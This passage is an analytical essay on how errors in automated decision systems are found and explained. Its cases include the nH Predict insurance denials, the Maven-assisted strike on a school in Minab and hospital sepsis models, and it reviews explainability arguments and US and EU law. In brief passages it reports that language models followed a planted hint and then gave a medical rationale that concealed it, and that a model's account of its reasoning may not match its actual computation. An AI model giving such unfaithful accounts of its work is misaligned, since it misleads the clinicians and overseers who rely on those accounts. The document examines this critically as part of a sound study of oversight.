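News stories often give nH Predict an error rate of 90%, a figure that HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces to a complaint patients' families filed in 2023. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On these figures, the overall error rate could be anywhere from under 0.2% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

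Government figures are more informative but have the same gap. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials and that insurers reversed 95% of those. About 17% of all denials (0.18 × 0.95) were therefore overturned, but the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but the sickest may be the least able to. Reviewing a random sample of the unchallenged denials would narrow the range, as opening random files would for the benefits office.

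Of the appeals against naviHealth's denials, 97% succeeded. This reflects badly on naviHealth's reviews but doesn't test nH Predict. The figures cover admission requests, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the software for those in May 2023. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* adds that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 14% for nursing facilities. The company says it does not use nH Predict for the first two types of facility, and if so, the software can't have caused naviHealth's highest denial rates.

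The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, may produce better evidence. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether the company broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, whether it was designed to replace physicians' judgment, and how the company's AI review board assessed it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the data, rules or source code, because the court was not persuaded that they are relevant to a claim of breach of contract.

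That seems right for the question before the court, because emails and performance targets are better evidence than source code of whether physicians or software made the decisions. However, the case might then end without anyone outside the company learning how accurate the predictions are.

According to a Senate report also mentioned in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using the contractor and the software together, the increase can't be attributed to either one alone.

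Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add another defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### The school in Minab

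On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as one. Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

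The military entered the site, with its old classification, into Maven, a Palantir system that combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff choose and manage targets. The officials said that some staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true, because software can work as its maker intended while its users expect a check that it does not perform. According to the newspaper, Palantir has added a function since the strike that looks for such inconsistencies.

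In the terms of the hypothetical hospital example, this was a wrong input, and finding it did not require understanding Maven because the evidence was in commercially available photographs. A recommendation that gave "Revolutionary Guard facility" as its reason would only have made the target look more legitimate, but adding the date when someone last confirmed that classification might have prompted a second look.

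Officials told the newspaper in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. The accounts of what went wrong therefore rest mostly on anonymous officials.

### Review at volume

In most of these cases, a person could in principle have stopped the decision but may not have had time to. US health insurers process more than five billion claims a year, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*. Spending five minutes on each claim would take more than 200,000 people working full time. Knight writes that reviewers usually look at the complicated cases, glance at the rest and approve those in a batch. The system then records a name and a time for each decision, as though someone had considered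 it.

Patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors used an automated tool to deny claims in batches, at about one per second, which would leave no time to open a file. Cigna is contesting the case. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people.

At naviHealth, one case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour per patient for gathering records, attending meetings, calling relatives and running the software. The physicians who make the final decision may also have little time for each case. When employees complained about one who kept overruling them, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". (The company says it trains its physicians to read every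 document in a case.)

Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of the work of preparing target lists in several minutes instead of hours. Forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the regional command's team for assessing risks to civilians from ten people to one, and no member of such a team looked at the Minab site. Officials don't know whether a review would have caught the error, but it would have required someone to consider who was using the building.

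Even a quick check can become a burden when most alerts are false. In the test of Epic's second sepsis model, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. At two minutes per score, that would take between 48 minutes and more than two hours. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which saves time but could hide a patient's decline during that period.

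How often reviewers overrule the software is a poor measure of the quality of review, because a low rate can have several causes. Reviewers who overrule 1% of recommendations may have excellent software, or they may be approving recommendations with little scrutiny. Planting known errors, as in the hospital's audits, would show which is true. The rate may also be low because reviewers are discouraged from disagreeing. Former naviHealth employees said that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining.

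Good software can make people worse at catching its errors over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on them more. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to say how strong this effect would be in an office where people do the same job for years.

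### Whether anyone can reconstruct an old recommendation

To investigate a decision from last March, an analyst needs the inputs as they stood then, the software version that was running and the output it gave. If any of these is missing, the analyst can only find out what the system would recommend today.

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's first model because their hospital had kept its scores. MiDAS was even easier to review. Its rule was simple and the wage reports still existed, so the agency could recheck tens of thousands of findings years later.

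nH Predict would be harder to reconstruct, because its estimate depends on the other patients in its database as well as on the formula. Suppose the people most like Walter had stayed for an average of 16.6 days in 2019, and the company has since added patients with longer stays. Running her details again might now give 19 days, and nobody could tell from this whether the original estimate had been a mistake. The company would need a copy of the database from 2019, or at least a list of the patients it had compared her with.

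Patients often do not have even the software's output. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told STAT that she usually finds the software's report only after filing a legal complaint. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* quotes UnitedHealth's lawyers, who asked for an extra month partly because records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect.

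Knight claims that most health plans can show that someone looked at a past decision, but that far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation at the time. This is plausible, but Knight gives no figures, and the article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in how insurers manage their data. However common the problem is, a log that records only which reviewer clicked a button and when cannot help anyone find out why a patient lost her coverage.

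### The five cases compared

Nobody found the error in any of these cases through an explanation of a single recommendation. The best-known successes of explanation tools, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data and the side markers on chest X-rays, came from people studying a model rather than using it to make decisions.

| System | Kind of error | How long it lasted | Who found it, and how | Would explaining one recommendation have shown it? | Main obstacle |
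|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Shortcut; poor performance at new hospitals | Since 2018; still in use in August 2025 | Hospital researchers compared scores with outcomes | Perhaps the use of antibiotics, but not the missed patients | Secrecy, and too little local testing |
| Care-management score | Target error | Unclear; the patient data start in 2013 and the study appeared in 2019 | Outside researchers compared how ill people with the same score were | No | Access to scores and health records |
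| MiDAS | Wrong input, which the software created by averaging wages | October 2013 to 2015 | Claimants and lawyers, through appeals and a lawsuit | Yes | Neither scale nor a complex method; the agency gave people no usable reason |
| nH Predict | Disputed: possible target error, and an average that staff say became a deadline | Since at least 2019, according to critics | Patients, lawyers, employees and reporters, from charts, appeals and internal documents | Probably not | Secrecy about the data and how staff used the predictions |
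| Maven and the Minab strike | Wrong input (an outdated classification) | About nine years | An analyst noticed changes in 2019; investigators traced the failure after the strike | Only if it gave the date of the last check | Neither; the evidence was visible but did not reach the main database |

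## Whether a recommendation must be understood before it is used

Some people draw a simple conclusion from the difficulty of auditing these systems, which is that nobody should use them for grave decisions. The argument has three premises:

1. To use a system responsibly for grave decisions, people must be able to catch its errors.
2. To catch its errors, people must understand the reasons for its recommendations.
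3. People cannot understand those reasons when the model is very large.

If all three are true, people should not let very large models guide grave decisions. But the conclusion follows only if the premises are about the same people and the same errors. The claim that errors must be caught is most convincing if it means that somebody must catch them before they do too much damage. The claim that understanding is necessary is most convincing for a nurse who has a single alert and no other way to check it. Someone could accept both claims and still reject the conclusion, because an analyst who counts outcomes may catch errors that the nurse can't.

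### Who has to catch the errors, and when

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight among people who work at different speeds. A radiologist may correct a single report, a developer may watch for falling accuracy over several weeks, and a compliance officer may order retraining after reading patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so it can succeed even if the radiologist misses some errors.

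Catching errors late is enough if the organisation can reverse its decisions. A benefits office that learns in June that its software misread wage reports in March can repay the money, but a hospital that learns it withdrew treatment from patients who would have lived can only protect future patients. When a decision can't be reversed, as with the hospital's or the strike on the school in Minab, someone has to catch the error in the individual case beforehand. In Minab, catching it would not have required understanding the software.

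One objection is that a tool can be used responsibly as long as it makes fewer errors than the alternative. Suppose doctors misjudge 50 patients in 1,000 and a tool misjudges 20. A hospital that rejects the tool because nobody can tell which 20 it gets wrong accepts 30 extra errors per 1,000 patients. But the hospital can know that the tool misjudges 20 only if somebody identified its errors in a test. People must therefore still be able to catch errors in a sample, though not necessarily every error in use.

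### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London disputes the need to understand the reasons for a recommendation before using it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium works in bipolar disorder. Doctors were right to use both because they had good evidence of the benefits.

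London adds that medical theories are often wrong or incomplete, so a convincing mechanism guarantees little. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. Any doctor could follow this reasoning, but it took a count of deaths to expose the error. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

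The comparison with drugs has limits. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a risk score may not mean the same thing in each. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. Drug trials also compare patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. The equivalent for the hospital tool would be a trial of its alerts, which is much more demanding than comparing old scores with old outcomes. London's argument therefore supports only systems that have been tested similarly well, in conditions like those where people will use them.

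Knowing a mechanism can also help where no trial has been done. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug can reduce the dose for a patient with kidney failure, even if the trials excluded such patients. Nobody can reason this way from 2,000 weights fitted to past cases, so the hospital has to test the tool on patients with kidney failure or stop using it for them. Being able to reason about untested cases seems to be the best reason to understand a system, although the heart drugs show that reasoning from a mechanism can go badly wrong.

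### Reliability judged from outside

Computational reliabilism bases trust on the reliability of a process. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it from simulations to machine learning. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. People can't observe this tendency directly, so they must infer it from what he calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as validation against clinical data. Others concern how well the algorithm fits established science and expert knowledge, and whether a wider community has tested and debated its results.

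Durán does not think accuracy is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on the same ranking measure as the sepsis models. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than chance. Durán accepts that the network sorted these photographs well but denies that anyone was justified in believing that a particular person was a criminal, because no accepted body of knowledge connects crime with facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

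Durán also thinks explaining the network would not have helped, since an account of how it produced its outputs can't justify them. That seems too strong, because a list of the facial features it used could alert a reader that none were relevant to crime. He acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue along these lines.

Critics of reliabilism answer that average reliability can hide serious failures. Taken literally, Durán's definition is easy to meet. If 3% of patients on a ward deteriorate, a tool that predicts "stable" for everyone is right 97% of the time but useless. Durán could reply that the tool would do badly on other indicators, but he offers no general rule for weighing indicators that conflict.

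Durán does accept that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. (A mismatch with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, but it is a good reason to investigate.)

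Reliability is even harder to establish for one person, who belongs to many groups at once. Suppose the hospital audits 1,000 recommendations and finds that 98% are right, but only four concern women over 80 who take warfarin and have kidney failure. Even if all four were right, the error rate for such women could be as high as 53%, because a tool with that error rate would still get four in a row right about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The audit may therefore justify buying the tool but give little reason to trust it with a particular patient.

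### Validation instead of explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a conclusion close to London's in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map may show which part of a lung the network used but not what it found there, and doctors tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, both at the developers' own hospital and elsewhere. They still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing models.

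Evidence from experiments and deployed systems mostly supports relying on validation rather than explanations. Heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased advice, and researchers exposed the faults in Epic's sepsis model and the care-management score by comparing scores with patients' records. But validation requires a record of the right answer, which a benefits office does not have for files it never opened.

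A system can also pass validation without improving its users' decisions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the dispatchers had, and did so sooner. In a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them.

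The alerts came without reasons, which Hildt suggests may have made dispatchers hesitate to act on them. Poor training and frequent false alarms are also possible causes, and no study has investigated which mattered. With explanations, dispatchers might have followed more of the correct alerts, but they might also have sent ambulances to more false ones. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the explanations as well as the alerts and count how many patients survived. Hildt thinks the dispute over explanations in medicine remains unresolved partly because such data are lacking, and expects the answer to vary between tools.

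### Whether people meet the same standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan object that people could not meet the standard either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they argue that critics of AI often ask for a kind of transparency that nobody expects from a judge or a doctor. A doctor explains a diagnosis by citing symptoms and test results, but she can't describe what her neurons did.

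Even the reasons people do give can be unfaithful. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Shoppers said they chose based on quality, and none spontaneously mentioned position. The language models that followed a planted hint and then gave a medical reason for their answer did much the same.

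The comparison weakens the case for rejecting a system just because nobody can follow its computation, but people and software may still need different safeguards. A doctor who always misjudges a certain kind of patient harms only the patients she sees, while a model with the same fault can repeat it in hundreds of hospitals. Colleagues can also ask the doctor follow-up questions, and they know from long experience how people go wrong.

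Software is easier to test than a person in some ways. An auditor can run a model on 2,500 loan applications, change one sentence in each and run it again, whereas a human loan officer would remember the first versions or get tired. It therefore seems reasonable to demand much more testing of software than of people, without demanding a better account of its reasons.

### Using a readable model instead

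The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts much of the worry about opaque models but thinks people can usually avoid using them. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* recommends models that people can read in full. She argues that such models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data has meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure.

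One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score for criminal defendants. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. On data from Florida, a rule with three conditions predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rule predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. With this rule, a defendant could check in a minute whether the court had counted his offences correctly.

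Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such rules to exist. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely at least one is simple. Developers can't know whether a simple model would do until they try to build one, so she suggests requiring them to at least report how well the best readable model performs.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a model must be opaque to be accurate, and the pneumonia models support it. It is less helpful for photographs, free text or DNA. Readable models can also have errors that their readers don't recognise. The Florida rule, for example, predicts arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the rule will tend to overstate the risk for its residents, and anyone can read all three conditions without noticing this.

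Rudin's proposal changes what the original argument recommends, because there is little reason to accept the risks of an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. If no readable model comes close, a hospital that refuses the opaque one may have to accept worse predictions, and it should find out how much worse before it decides.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

A separate argument for explanations holds that institutions owe reasons to the people whose lives they affect, even if their software is accurate. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to know how institutions make decisions so they can represent their own interests. For example, a woman who learns that a lender rejected her because of her short employment history can wait and apply again, or argue that her years of caring for a parent should not count against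 her. She could do neither if the lender told her only that its software is 99% accurate.

In medicine the claim rests partly on the patient's right to choose. Hildt argues that people who don't know how a recommendation came about can decide only whether to rely on it. Mrs Jones can't weigh the pain in her joints against the risk of bleeding if all she knows is that the software recommends stopping ibuprofen. But the reasons she needs are medical, and her doctor can explain them without knowing what caused the software to recommend stopping.

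In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue against relying on a right to explanation. They say that people harmed by a bad decision usually want it corrected, and that outside audits may help them more than explanations. That is probably true of the patients whose scores underestimated their needs because of a target error. It is less true of the people Michigan's software accused of fraud, because they could have refuted the accusation if they had known the reason for it.

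An inaccurate reason could leave a person worse off than no reason at all, because she might spend a year correcting something that had no effect on the decision. Faithfulness therefore matters more for the person affected than for a pharmacist who only wants to check a dose.

US credit law has long included a duty of this kind. A lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, which works well when a score depends on a few large factors. If 1,000 inputs count equally against an applicant, four of them account for only 0.4% of the basis for refusal, and the lender could have picked almost any other four. The lender would have to combine inputs into broader reasons, such as "too much debt", and make sure that each one had a real effect on the decision.

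### What the law requires people to see

These laws give information to different people, and they do not all apply yet:

| Legal text | Who must be able to see or do something | What the law requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, independent-review criterion | The health professional who uses the software | A way to review the basis of a recommendation | Now, as a condition of exemption from device regulation |
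| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Instructions that allow it to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | The ability to understand its limits, notice anomalies and override it | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
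| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The person affected by an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Now |

### Independent review in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) sets out the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as diagnoses and test results, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

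Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a medical device, and the regulator can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. US law therefore doesn't adopt the argument that people should use only what they understand. If a professional can't check the basis of the advice, the regulator checks the product instead, which is closer to what London and Ghassemi recommend. (US regulators often authorise a device because it resembles an earlier one, so the evidence may fall well short of a trial.)

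The FDA, which regulates medical devices, issued its current guidance on this test in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the test in another way.

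One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It passes if it identifies the guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and reports any information missing from the record. Another example is software that ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, marking those that best match the patient's diagnosis and demographics.

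In these examples, the "basis" is mostly the evidence for a recommendation, and much less the computation that produced it. A language model with billions of parameters might therefore come closer to passing than a simple formula with 2,000 weights. If the model recommends that Mrs Jones stop taking ibuprofen and links to the warning on the drug's label, her doctor can read the warning. But the FDA also considers it helpful for doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, and a language model's account of that may not match what it actually did.

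The invented hospital tool would almost certainly fail because its alerts are urgent. The FDA reasons that professionals who have to act quickly have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure worsens automation bias. It treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or predicts heart trouble within 24 hours, as a device, but is more lenient towards an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. It has not said where the line falls between these cases, and the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) criticises this omission for leaving developers uncertain.

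Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA used to consider urgency when it asked whether software merely supports a professional's judgment, and now considers it when asking whether the professional can independently review the recommendation. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that fails only because it gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The change excludes urgent alerts from this policy, because they also fail the independent-review criterion.

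Suppose the developers avoided the urgency problem by building a version that predicts hospital admissions over the next year. They would still have to describe how to obtain each of the 2,000 inputs, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. At 30 words per input, the description would run to 60,000 words. The FDA suggests putting the most important information first and providing the rest on request. That would make the description easier to use, but it would still be just as hard to check.

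The relevance of the inputs would be a bigger obstacle than their number. The FDA requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of patient information to care. In one of its examples, the FDA is lenient with a calculator that predicts cardiovascular risk from a handful of familiar measurements, but not if the calculator also uses genetic data whose relevance nobody has established. Doctors have no accepted guideline on what the hour of the last blood test means for a patient's future. Many of the thousands of weak inputs would probably have the same problem, so the software would remain a device. That seems right, because a doctor could not judge those inputs even with unlimited time.

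Meeting the criterion doesn't show that doctors will catch errors. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether their design lets professionals review the basis for a recommendation. People in experiments often accepted wrong advice along with its explanation, so a test with deliberately wrong recommendations would be much better evidence than a well-written label. The criterion also covers only what professionals can see, not what patients can.

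### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any information that helps to explain its output.

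The hospital tool could comply with this, despite Rao's regulatory theorem. Its developers could explain that a score of 0.23 means about 23 in 100 similar patients deteriorate within 48 hours, and report where the tool is less accurate.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A hospital could satisfy part of this by giving nurses a button to dismiss alerts. But a nurse with that button would not notice 60 inputs from a broken data feed, whereas an analyst with a page of totals for each feed could, so the hospital would do better to have the analyst watch for such anomalies.

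Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can find them, and whether any available action would help. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make staff responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A hospital that names a nurse as overseer but gives her 20 seconds per alert might formally meet an oversight requirement and still create this problem.

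Neither article applies yet. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital tool.

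Many existing systems will be exempt even after those dates. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply may keep selling that model in the European Union without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The exemption could discourage some developers from redesigning an old model, even when its training data no longer reflects current conditions.

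Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for an explanation, if the organisation used the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike the data protection rules on fully automated decisions.

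It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the articles on high-risk systems in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. However, one of the postponed sections contains the provision that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then. It may also lack the information it needs for an explanation, because Article 13 does not require developers to supply it until the same date.

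An organisation using a system with thousands of weak inputs could probably comply, because it has to explain the decision but not every part of the score. A benefits office could tell a claimant that software selected her file for inspection, that an inspector then found two jobs she had not reported, and that this was why her payments stopped. Explaining the decision would be harder if it had been based on the score alone. Patients on the invented ward would probably have no right to such an explanation, since Article 86 does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

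### The Court of Justice on automated credit scores

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too poor. She asked how the assessment worked.

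The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to change the inputs and run the model again.

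The suggestion works well when one or two facts decided the outcome, but much less informative for a system with thousands of weak inputs. Suppose 1,000 facts each add 0.05 to an applicant's risk score, and each would subtract 0.05 if it were different. Her score is 0.35 above the limit. Changing one fact lowers it by 0.10, so it takes four changes to bring her under the limit. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four facts out of 1,000, and each gives a true statement of what would have changed the decision. The company could choose to tell her about four facts that she can't change or that sound respectable.

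A better explanation would give the total for each group of facts, such as debts or past payments, and how far that total would have to change. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, so she could check all 1,000 facts herself. She would be more likely than any auditor to notice that one of the debts belonged to someone else.

The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right therefore covers some systems with a person nominally in charge, but probably not a hospital alert system where nurses examine each patient before acting.

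Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority with access to the model could run it on thousands of other applicants and compare its scores with who paid their bills, which the customer can't do.
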